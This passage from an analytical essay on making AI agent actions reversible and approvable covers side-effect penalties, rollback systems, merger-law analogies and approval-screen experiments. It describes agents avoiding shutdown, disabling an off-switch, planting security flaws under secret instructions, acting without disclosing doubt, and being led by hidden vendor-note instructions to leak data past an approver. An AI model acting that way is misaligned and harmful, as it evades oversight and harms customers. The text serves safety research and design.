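The sum runs over every state *x*, and states that have become easier to reach add nothing.

Suppose a customer's account can be active, suspended or closed. The agent can suspend or close an active account in one step, and reactivate or close a suspended one in one step. Nobody can reopen a closed account.

| Reachability of | From active | From suspended | From closed |
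| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Suspended | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Closed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the agent does nothing the account stays active, so "active" is the baseline. Suspending the account makes "active" harder to reach by 0.1 and changes nothing else for the worse, so it scores 0.1 ÷ 3, or about 0.03. Closing the account puts both "active" and "suspended" out of reach, so it scores (1 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 0.63. (If the agent had to reactivate a suspended account before closing it, suspending would score about 0.06.)

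Suppose the customer also has a payroll payment due at six, which bounces if the account is suspended, and nobody can undo a bounced payment. The account now has six possible states, because each of the original three can come with or without a bounced payment. At nine the account is suspended and the payment has bounced, so the agent can no longer reach any of the three states without a bounced payment. Their reachabilities from the baseline were 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the loss is 2.8 and the score is 2.8 ÷ 6, or about 0.47. Lifting the suspension leaves the score at 0.47, because it doesn't make any of those three states reachable again.

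The same suspension scores 0.03 or 0.47, depending on whether the designer thought of the payment. Extra facts can also lower a score. At two o'clock, before the payment is due, the suspension scores 0.1 ÷ 6, or about 0.02, because the formula divides the same small loss by a larger number of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but people would then have to say which facts matter, and the measure was meant to work without a list of every possible kind of damage.

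The low score at 2 a.m. is also misleading because the harm comes later. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare what would happen after the action with what would happen after inaction, assuming the agent does nothing further in either case. The 2 a.m. score would then include the bounced payment, provided the agent could predict it.

### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of facts. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small simulated grids, including one where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that compared the world with its starting state took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating the sushi, which would be irreversible. A billing agent with that baseline might stop customers from spending their own money.

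In another grid, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. When its baseline was the world in which it had never acted, some versions of the penalty led it to save the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, because this brought the world closer to the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step fixed the problem, since the agent is then penalized for a change only once.

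Their measure also improves on a simpler one, which is based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline. Under the simpler measure, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both receive the maximum penalty of 1, so after an agent's first irreversible mistake, the penalty gives it no further reason to be careful.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent can achieve rather than in which states it can reach. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward it could expect to earn on goal *i*, counting later rewards for less, if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

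Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

*R* is the reward for the task and λ sets how cautious the agent is. Scale is usually the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), so the goals' units don't affect the result. If the agent could earn 10 on each of two goals after doing nothing, but 9 and 12 after an action, the penalty is 1 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.1.

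The penalty applies to gains in what an agent can achieve as well as to losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that expects its designers to shut it down. The agent can achieve more by hiding than by allowing the shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gives itself new permissions.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In simple grids, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The method failed one test, in which the agent could disable an off-switch, because the version that looked only one step ahead barely penalised the effect. With the discount of 0.996 used there, disabling the switch incurred a penalty of 1, while a comparison with actually being shut down would have given 250.

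Another weakness of both measures is that they concern what the *agent* can reach or achieve. If a billing agent left a customer unable to pay her staff, she would lose a great deal, but the agent would lose almost nothing unless one of the auxiliary goals depended on her payroll.

### From side effects to tool calls

Checking whether each state can be reached from every other is impractical outside very simple environments, and nobody can list all the states of a real company. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which traces this line of research, notes that work on language-model agents has mostly examined risky actions during testing, for example by having a model imitate the real tools. Some recent systems apply the older ideas to decisions agents make in real use.

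In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the *Q* values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker language models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and for a cautious baseline action. Software raises the penalty's weight, λ, after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one, to hold the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target. They tested this on 300 programming tasks, and in about half of them the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw. With a target of 5 per cent, flawed code got through in 5.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 55 per cent without the penalty. The penalty also reduced the share of tasks solved from 29 per cent to 14.3 per cent.

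The guarantee assumes that the baseline action does no harm. In the billing case, the baseline action is to wait, which may let an intruder collect refunds all night. The overseers' scores also now measure how different an action looks to them rather than its reversibility.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, come closer to checking whether a particular tool call can be undone. Before the agent acts, their program searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse the action, using a hand-written list of which tools undo which. Each reversing step gets a score between 0 and 1. A true inverse keeps its full weight from the list, while a compensating step loses a share for whatever it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee. Steps that use something up or affect the outside world irreversibly score 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks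 the action if that score is below 0.8.

On simulated airline tasks, four of six models did better with this check. But across airline, retail and telecom tasks, only eight of eighteen combinations of model and task type improved, and stronger models often did worse. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores don't directly measure prevented harm. The list has the same weakness as the three-state calculation. If it gives "reactivate" as the inverse of "suspend" and omits payroll, a suspension will easily pass the check.

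### Rollback and compensation

Database engineers have long grouped changes into transactions, each of which takes effect either as a whole or not at all. Until a transaction commits, the system can hide its changes from other users and roll them back by discarding them.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. The system makes an agent's file changes in a private copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue until it has checked the task as a whole. In 45 tasks with a hidden risk, such as a message that draws on a secret the agent read earlier, Cordon stopped every harmful effect before it was committed, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Rolling back local changes took a median of about four milliseconds. But once a message has left the queue, the system can only record it or try to compensate for it. Cordon makes many actions reversible by turning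 them into preparatory versions. This can't help with the suspension, because a suspension held in a queue doesn't block anyone's access to the account.

Long transactions also tie up records that other work needs. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. If one fails, the system runs *compensating transactions* to make up for those already completed. For example, closing an account could be a saga that cancels the scheduled payments, refunds the balance and removes the login. If the last step failed, the system would charge the refunded amount again and reinstate the payments.

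The weakness is that each step takes effect as soon as it commits, so other people and programs can respond before the saga is over. In this example, the customer might spend the refund, and compensation would then create a debt that did not exist before the saga began.

### Undo systems for language-model agents

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects on the outside world are even rarer.

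*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025), one of the better-known systems, repairs faults in cloud services and requires that a repair attempt leave the service no worse than before. Kang and colleagues describe a separate undo agent that lists the actions taken and reverses them if the service gets worse. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. Undo worked well there partly because the system could measure the service's health and judge each attempt quickly. A billing company has no similar measurement to show whether it has locked out an honest customer.

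The information needed to undo an action has to be saved before the action is taken. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, the system has no record of what it contained. In *CoAgent* (2026), a control system for groups of agents, each tool therefore has a "prepare" stage that saves whatever its "reverse" stage will need. Payments and external emails have no reverse stage, so they wait until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work.

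Systems differ in how they treat actions with no known way to undo them. The software in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's calls and, after a failure, works backwards through them looking for compensating actions. If it finds none for a tool, it treats the tool as having had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier does the opposite, treating any call it doesn't recognise as irreversible. This is the safer default for a permission rule, because a missing entry then leads to a request for approval rather than an unapproved action.

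Commercial products have similar limits. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that the security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature that restores files, databases and settings from snapshots. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers, and actions outside a customer's systems, are harder to undo.

To undo an action, an agent must also know what has happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on business tasks in which a command succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but they recovered from a lost confirmation in only 46.7 per cent of cases on tasks they could otherwise complete. When agents simply tried again, they duplicated the effect in 53 per cent of runs, for example by charging a customer twice. Commercial models showed the same gap between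 completing a task and recovering from a fault.

Request identifiers, which let a service recognise a repeated command, eliminated duplicates on the three services that supported them. Repeating a command that only sets a value also did no extra harm. Restoring an earlier state can therefore be safer to retry than compensating for a change. If the billing agent can't confirm that it lifted a suspension, it can safely lift it again, but retrying an unconfirmed credit may pay the customer twice.

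### What a label can promise

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They suggest that agents take restorable actions and then notify someone, but ask before taking hard-to-recover ones. They class changes to access and availability as hard to recover, even when they are easy to reverse. Their suggested policy would therefore require approval for a suspension, even though the manager can lift it with a click.

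These labels are hard to get right. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI model's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed, so the review isn't an independent measure of accuracy, but it shows how much the label depends on these assumptions.

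The same command can be reversible in one setting and not in another. In browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. With a richer text editor, the unsaved draft was lost in all three browsers. A rule that calls "close tab" reversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

### Four ways undoing fails

Other people may see or rely on a change before it is reversed. The blogger miclchen notes in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* that people may read a chat message before the sender deletes it, and that a company can withdraw a job offer only at great cost. A customer who learns at 2:05 that she can't use her account may have moved her payroll to a competitor by 3:00. Not telling her about the suspension would avoid that reaction, but then she wouldn't know how to get back in. Waghmare and Sufi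 rate a message meant for outsiders as irreversible, but they rate a change that merely triggers a notification by how well someone can reverse the change itself. Their rating could therefore leave out the customer's reaction to the notice.

An action may do harm before it is undone. If an agent switches off security logging for an hour, the records for that hour are never created, so no backup contains them. An intruder who was active during that hour may have left no trace. The bounced payroll is a similar case. The harm depends on how long the change lasts and what was due to happen in that time, and a quick undo at the end makes no difference. The company can reduce the harm only beforehand, by shortening the interval or by keeping the function going in another way, such as with a second log that the agent can't touch.

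Undoing a change may destroy later work that depends on it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then had someone else edit a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the second person's work every time. A merge that compared the saved, edited and current versions removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added since. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that checked only for that match would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

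In the billing case, suppose a support worker corrects the customer's address at eight. Restoring the whole account from a copy made at two would erase that correction, so the manager should reverse only the suspension. Reversing a single change becomes harder when several agents are working on the same records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

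Finally, people may notice an action too late to undo it. miclchen cites Gmail, which allows 30 seconds to unsend a message, and Google Calendar, which keeps deleted events for 30 days. *NaSh* (2025), which describes a command-line assistant, proposes that services report such limits with every response. When one service relies on another, the earlier deadline would apply to both. If the billing company can restore an account for a month but its payroll partner accepts changes only until five, the six o'clock payroll must be saved by five. The manager wakes up after that, so she can't undo this part of the suspension.

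In the expected-loss rule, the chance of a successful undo must include the chance that someone notices the mistake in time. If an undo button works 99.5 per cent of the time but people notice the mistake in time only 95 per cent of the time, about 94.5 per cent of mistakes are undone. That is well below the 98.5 per cent at which acting and asking have the same expected loss in the earlier example.

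### Who must be able to undo

Relative reachability counts a state as reachable if the agent *could* get there by acting in the best possible way, whether or not it would. A billing agent that is convinced it has caught a fraudster could restore the account at any moment but may never do so. Waghmare and Sufi also ask whether the acting party can restore the earlier state. That test is reasonable for a tool that checks an agent's own calls, but an approval rule exists to protect someone else's decision.

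Turner and colleagues recognise this when they explain why their penalty counts gains. They argue that the agent must remain able to pursue the right goal, but also that its designers must remain able to correct it. In the billing case, the manager must be able to lift the suspension without the agent's help. If she finds the agent has suspended a hundred customers by mistake, she will probably revoke its credentials first. If only the agent can lift suspensions, she then can't restore the accounts.

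An on-call supervisor could restore access while the manager is asleep, and so could the agent if it had clear conditions for doing so. The customer is likely to notice a mistaken suspension before anyone else, so she should be able to start the restoration, even if someone else has to complete it. If completing it depends on a bank or a payroll provider, the company can't promise when it will be done.

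A useful explanation of how far this suspension can be undone would be fairly long. It might include the fact that the supervisor can restore access within ten minutes of the customer's call, at no charge, and without altering changes other people have since made to the account. It would also have to include the fact that nobody can restore a payroll run missed at six.

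## Whether partial and interim steps bring about the restricted result

Even if the manager can lift a suspension with a click, the agent may already have carried out part of the decision she reserved for herself. European Union merger law addresses this problem in detail because companies that must wait for approval of a deal often start on part of it early.

### The ban on merging early

Under EU competition law, companies planning a large merger or takeover must notify the European Commission and may not carry out the deal until the Commission clears it. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its turnover for a breach, which lawyers call "gun jumping".

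The rules apply to deals that bring about a lasting change of control over a company. Control means being able to exercise decisive influence over the company's business, whether or not anyone does. But as the Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Altice Group Lux Sàrl c Commission européenne* (2023), the rules don't define what it means to "implement" a deal, so the courts have had to decide which early steps count.

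A company can also ask the Commission for permission to act before clearance. The Commission considers how waiting would affect the companies and third parties and how much the deal threatens competition, and it can attach conditions to the permission. Merger law therefore combines a broad ban with a separate permission for interim steps, as under the third view.

### Ernst & Young and the notice to KPMG

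In 2013 the Danish firms in the accounting network KPMG agreed to merge with a rival, EY. According to Mondaq's *European Court of Justice Provides Guidance on Scope of the Standstill Obligation*, KPMG Denmark gave notice immediately after signing that it was leaving the international network. Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ provides guidance on gun jumping in Danish EY KPMG merger* (2018) notes that it left only after the merger had been cleared. The Danish Competition Council still found that the firms had broken Denmark's version of the ban. EY sued, and the Danish court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU rule.

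Lexxion's *2018:371 Ernst & Young v Konkurrenceradet* reports the Court's ruling that companies implement a merger only through a transaction that contributes to the change of control, even if only partly, or only in practice and not in law. Giving notice in circumstances like these did not contribute to the change of control, even if the notice affected the market. The Competition Council then conceded the case, according to a record from the Sø- og Handelsretten, Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court.

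After giving notice, KPMG Denmark might have found it hard to rejoin the network if the merger had fallen through. But the notice gave EY no influence over the firm, so the ban didn't cover it, however hard it was to reverse. Similarly, the billing agent can't unsend a message warning the customer about a foreign login, but sending one does nothing to close her account.

### Canon's interim owner

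Toshiba wanted to record the sale of its medical-equipment subsidiary in its accounts by 31 March 2016, before competition authorities could approve a sale to Canon. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) describes how the companies arranged this. On 17 March, MS Holding, a company created for the purpose, bought voting shares in the subsidiary for about €800. Canon paid Toshiba the full price of about €5.28 billion for options on the remaining voting shares, and about €40 for the only non-voting share. The Commission cleared the takeover in September, and Canon used its options in December.

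Canon argued that it had obeyed the rules because it took control only after clearance. The Commission nevertheless fined it a total of €28 million for failing to notify the deal in time and for implementing it early. The General Court, which hears challenges to Commission decisions, upheld the fines. It reasoned that control can't be partial, because a company either has decisive influence or doesn't. Partial implementation therefore can't require partial control, and a step qualifies if it contributes to the eventual change of control.

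The interim sale contributed to Canon's takeover. The Commission could still have stopped Canon from becoming the owner, but Toshiba had already given up the subsidiary and irreversibly received its money, and Canon alone could decide who would eventually own the business. The Court also considered whether the companies would have made the interim deal without the takeover. MS Holding's purchase made sense only as part of it.

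### Altice's veto rights

Altice, a telecommunications group, agreed in December 2014 to buy PT Portugal from the Brazilian operator Oi. IEU Monitoring's *Altice Europe v Commission* (2021) reports that the contract gave Altice a say in PT Portugal's business before the European Commission had cleared the deal. PT Portugal needed Altice's consent to change its prices, appoint senior managers, or sign or amend many kinds of contract. The Commission found that Altice had intervened in running the company seven times and had received sensitive information.

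The Commission imposed two fines of €62.25 million each on Altice in 2018. The courts later reduced the fine for late notification, partly because Altice had told the Commission about its plans early. LexBlog's *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun Jumping Violation* (2023) gives the final amount of that fine as €52,912,500, which brought the total to about €115.2 million.

Several of Altice's arguments resemble ones that someone might use to defend the billing agent's suspension.

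| Altice's argument | The Court of Justice's answer | A similar defence of the suspension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clauses applied for only a short time | The change of control must be lasting, but a step that contributes to it can be temporary | It ends at nine |
| Altice didn't need the clauses to acquire the shares | A step can contribute without being necessary | The agent could close an account without suspending it first |
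| Oi could ignore the clauses and merely owe compensation | A duty to get consent, backed by compensation, can give decisive influence | The customer can phone to get back in |
| The Commission had no completed takeover to undo | The Commission's power to reverse a deal doesn't define the breach | The account still exists |

The Court of Justice of the European Union also explained that the ban must cover partial steps, because companies could otherwise complete a takeover through a series of smaller transactions, and the Commission would be reviewing a deal that had already happened.

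Altice relied on a passage in the Ernst & Young judgment that seemed to exempt any step that wasn't necessary for the change of control. The Court replied that the passage addressed the different issue of when several linked transactions form a single merger. This leaves the boundary between preparatory steps and restricted ones less clear than it looked in 2018. The General Court had already observed that there was no settled criterion for calling a measure merely preparatory.

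Buyers may still protect what they have agreed to buy, but the courts found that Altice's clauses went beyond preserving PT Portugal's value. They gave Altice a veto over ordinary contracts of any size, and Altice hadn't shown that this was necessary.

### Applying the test to the customer's account

To use this test, the manager would have to say what result she is reserving for herself. EU law defines control, but she has only mentioned "closing" an account. Suppose she means the permanent loss of a customer.

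Filling in the closure form doesn't contribute to the restricted result as long as the form stays in her queue. Holding refunds to the new card doesn't either, and is similar to a clause that only preserves a company's value. Blocking every large refund goes further than protection requires, as Altice's veto over ordinary contracts did.

A suspension until nine contributes to a permanent loss if the customer is likely to leave after missing payroll, or if the company's software automatically closes suspended accounts. It does not if the suspension lapses and the customer carries on as before.

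The manager can apply the General Court's question about Canon's interim deal by asking whether the agent would have suspended the account if it had no prospect of closing it. An agent trying to protect employees' bank details would have suspended it anyway. But if the only danger is false refunds and the agent has already put those refunds on hold, the suspension protects very little. The manager can check this in the account records without relying on the agent's explanation.

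The test would also cover some steps that the customer doesn't notice at first. Suppose the agent leaves her account open but tells the payroll partner that the company is about to drop her. She can still log in, but the partner may start ending its own arrangements with her. Like Canon's payment to Toshiba, the message would bring the outcome closer before anyone had approved it.

If the manager means *any* loss of service, however, the test is too lenient, because a seven-hour suspension is then the result she reserved. Merger law can treat temporary steps as breaches because they lead to something lasting, but a night without service matters to the customer even if it leads to nothing. The Ernst & Young ruling is also limited because a step can fall outside the ban and still affect the market. Similarly, a step that contributes nothing to closing an account may still harm the customer.

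### Interim orders that settle the case

Some interim steps leave little to decide later. *N.W.L. Ltd v Woods* (1979), a House of Lords case, concerned the *Nawala*, a large cargo ship whose owners had registered it in Hong Kong and hired a Hong Kong crew for much less than the previous Norwegian crew had earned. The International Transport Workers' Federation threatened to have port workers refuse to handle the ship unless the owners accepted its terms for the crew's pay and conditions. The owners asked for an interim injunction against the federation's officials.

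An injunction would formally have lasted only until a trial, but the *Nawala* could have unloaded and sailed in the meantime. The officials would then have had little reason to go to trial. The House of Lords refused the owners' request for an injunction.

Under the usual English test for interim injunctions, the strength of each side's case matters only late in the analysis. Lord Diplock, who had set out that test four years earlier, explained in *NWL Ltd v Woods* that he had not designed it for cases where granting or refusing an injunction will in practice end the dispute. In those cases, if money can't make up for the loser's harm, the judge should also weigh how likely the applicant is to win at trial.

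By this reasoning, the evidence needed for a suspension should depend on how much will be left to decide in the morning. If the customer logs in once a week and has nothing due overnight, the suspension will leave almost the whole decision open, so fairly weak evidence might be enough. If she will probably leave after a missed payroll, the agent is in effect deciding whether the company keeps her, and it should have nearly as much evidence as the manager would need for a closure.

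Lord Diplock's point applies to refusals too. If an intruder could copy every employee's bank details by nine, waiting would also settle something permanently.

### Stays that buy time

American appeals courts use an even shorter interim step, the administrative stay. It puts a lower court's ruling on hold while the appeals court decides whether to keep it on hold for the whole appeal.

In *United States v. Texas*, a federal judge blocked a Texas law that made it a state crime to enter Texas illegally from another country. An appeals court put the judge's order on hold with an administrative stay, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Barrett (2024), joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that an administrative stay should last no longer than the court needs to make an intelligent decision about a longer stay. If it lasts too long, she wrote, the Supreme Court may have to treat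 it as the longer stay and review it accordingly.

She noted that the U.S. Supreme Court often issues administrative stays to allow time for briefing, and that these stays don't reflect a view of who should win. A court can therefore grant one without the usual analysis, but this is justified only while someone is working on the decision.

Pausing a ruling can still change a great deal outside the courtroom. In this case, pausing the judge's order allowed a new law to take effect. According to Vladeck, a law professor who writes about the Supreme Court, the Court's order put the law into effect on a Tuesday afternoon. The appeals court quickly scheduled a hearing and withdrew the stay, and by 10:44 that night the law was on hold again.

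Other stays have lasted longer. In a case from August 2024, a federal trial court in Texas kept a Homeland Security rule on hold for months under what it called an administrative stay, without applying the usual tests for an injunction.

A similar rule for the billing agent would permit a short hold on limited evidence only while someone with authority is considering the case. If the agent has not contacted anyone, no decision is pending, so the rule would not permit a hold. Once a supervisor has read the evidence, she should decide whether to suspend the account, and the hold should end. Extending it at nine because nobody has reviewed the case would turn it into an ordinary suspension, which needs stronger grounds.

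### Whether temporary arrangements last

People often keep whatever arrangement is already in place, even when changing it is easy. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that changed its retirement plan in 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up. Under the new rule, the company enrolled new employees automatically, at 3 per cent of their pay and in a low-risk fund, unless they opted out. Of those hired under the new rule, 86 per cent took part, compared with 49 per cent of those hired the year before. About three in five of the new participants kept both the default rate and the default fund, a combination that hardly anyone had chosen under the old rule.

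Those two groups joined the company at different times, so they may have differed in other ways. In an online experiment for *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42 per cent when people had to opt in, 82 per cent when they had to opt out, and 79 per cent when they had to choose without a default. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found a fairly large average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, although effects varied widely between studies.

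These results apply only partly to the billing case. Retirement savers may not notice for years that their default fund was a poor choice, but a customer who can't log in will probably complain within hours. The people in these studies were also deciding about their own affairs, while the manager is deciding about someone else's account. The studies don't measure how strongly the fear of blame would incline her to leave a suspension in place.

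The evidence strengthens the case for a fixed end time, because the manager may leave in place whatever arrangement she finds. The organ-donor experiment also suggests asking her to choose between restoring and suspending the account, with neither option preselected.

### Permitted steps that add up

Several steps can bring about a restricted result even if each step is acceptable by itself. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a "cumulative" authorization failure. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

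The request looks normal because the agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the raw invoices and to the user's original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen that makes this connection. It shows the user's original words, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. A monitoring program supplies the facts by tracking which files the agent used to make each new file. If a file draws on three others, the program assumes it may contain material from all three.

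They tested the screen on 80 volunteers, who each saw one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
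| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Organising it around the effect was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjustment. With only 20 people per design, that difference could be due to chance (the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). The new screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either design.

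In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of earlier steps, it caught only 16. When the monitor was used to block actions, the share of malicious runs in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. That agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with blocking, compared with 104 without it. These agents used small models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions, which many companies could not provide.

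The billing agent could cause a cumulative failure without hidden instructions. Suppose the manager lets it hold refunds, pause scheduled payments, and require an extra login check when something looks suspicious. Over twenty minutes, it holds a customer's refunds, pauses her payments, and then requires a code from a phone she has left at home. Her account is still open, but she can't use it. A program that checked each step separately would find three permitted actions.

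Hossain and colleagues' monitor could compare the agent's actions with the user's restriction because the restriction described an outcome (the auditor should receive only totals). The manager restricted an action, closing an account, and the agent has not closed anything. The manager could make the combined effect easier to detect by saying that no customer may lose the use of an account without her approval. The program could then compare what the customer can do after each step with what the customer could do at the start of the night.

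### Effects behind an approved command

A single approved command can also set off steps that the approver never sees. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this in programming agents in *Agent Approval Laundering*. In one case, an agent asked for approval to install the software packages a project needed. The record correctly named the install command, but the command also ran a script that wrote a file in the project. Ordinary development tools often work this way, so this can happen without anyone trying to deceive the approver. But an attacker who can edit such a script can hide a harmful effect behind a familiar command.

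A better decision rule can't solve this if the approver lacks the information to tell good requests from bad ones. Suppose two requests look identical to her, but only one should go ahead. If she accepts such requests with probability *p*, she is right about the one that should go ahead with probability *p* and about the other with probability 1 − *p*. If she accepts 90 per cent of them, she refuses only 10 per cent of the bad ones.

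Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared 111 approval requests with what happened when the commands ran. They sorted effects into six broad kinds, such as changing files or using the network. In 40 cases, the request left out at least one kind of effect that occurred. Allowing for what each command normally does reduced the count to 17, and inspecting the project's files reduced it to 13. These gaps in the descriptions didn't prove that anyone had authorized the wrong thing, and none of the 40 cases had a complete chain of evidence linking a recorded approval to the omitted effect.

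They also tried predicting the effects before commands ran. On 17 workflows they had not used to develop the method, including the predictions in the approval record reduced the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. But their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 test cases, including nine in which the command produced no additional kind of effect. A narrower rule would have required another approval in only seven cases, but would have missed two of the seven cases in which the original record was incomplete.

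The same gap could affect the billing company even if it has a supervisor on call. She might approve "suspend account until 9 a.m." without knowing that the payroll partner automatically cancels a suspended customer's next payment run. The agent would then have approval for the command but not for its most damaging effect. Its request should mention the six o'clock payroll as well as the loss of access.

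## How agents behave when a reversible route is open

A company that lets an agent take provisional steps on its own relies on the agent to choose those steps sensibly and report them. Several experiments from 2026 bear on whether agents do this. None offered an agent both a restricted action and a milder version of it, but one came fairly close.

### Adding an undo tool

In most of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a user asked the agent for something permanent, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's reservation, when two records matched the description. The agent could search for records, open them and carry out the cancellation. In a smaller test, they made the cancellation reversible. The cancellation tool's description told the agent that it could undo the action at any time, and a second tool restored cancelled records.

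They ran this test on 13 agents built on somewhat older models, in three versions, with 80 runs per agent for each:

- The search showed one matching reservation but counted two.
- The search listed both reservations, but the user first asked the agent to cancel a different one that was easy to identify.
- The search showed one reservation, and only the search tool's description warned that it returned just the first match.

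Several agents that had held back when the action was permanent went ahead when a reversible route was open. Four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often in the second version, and three acted 29 to 38 points more often in the third. Others had little room to change. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had already acted in every run of the first version when the cancellation was permanent.

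Zhao and colleagues' standard allows agents to act more often if they disclose their doubt in time, but these agents seldom did. In the first version, 12 of the 13 agents acted, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The scoring was lenient, since a final message counted as mentioning it if it contained a word such as "both" or "another".

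The undo tool made some agents readier to act, but it was much less useful because they didn't tell the user that two reservations matched. A user who doesn't know this has no reason to check which one the agent cancelled. At least one agent was able to report the problem. When the cancellation was permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other reservation in 63 per cent of the runs in which it acted on the first version, but by then the user could not reverse the cancellation.

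The test also left out the hardest part of the job, which is working out whether an action is reversible. The agents could read in the tool's description that it was. A real airline might restore a reservation only at a higher fare, or might already have sold the seat. The billing agent would have to decide for itself whether a suspension is reversible.

### What the newest models did

The reversible test did not include the three newest models that Zhao and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. In the main tasks, where the action was permanent, these models were much more careful than the earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each took the action. The figures for earlier agents are averages over 36 agents, or 35 for the test with a note.

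| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Both matching records | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One record and a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| One of two records, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84 | 38 | 81 | 68 |
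| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |

When the search count included a second record, the newest models opened it every time and then left both reservations alone. Most of the earlier agents opened it in fewer than half of their runs. The earlier agents cancelled a reservation in 8 per cent of the runs where they opened the second record and in 74 per cent of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that opening the record prevented the mistake, because the agents chose whether to open it and the more careful ones may have done so more often.

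The last row shows a limit that no model can overcome by being careful. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup gives the same results in two situations, an agent is equally likely in both to act before asking its first question. The search results contained no sign of the second reservation, so the newest models treated the one they saw as the only one.

The row above is more worrying for reversibility. The warning was in the tool's description rather than in the search result, and the newest models still acted in 38 to 81 per cent of runs. The facts that make an action hard to undo are often in documentation too. Even a very capable billing agent might miss that a suspension cancels the next payment run if this is in the payroll partner's manual but not in the account record.

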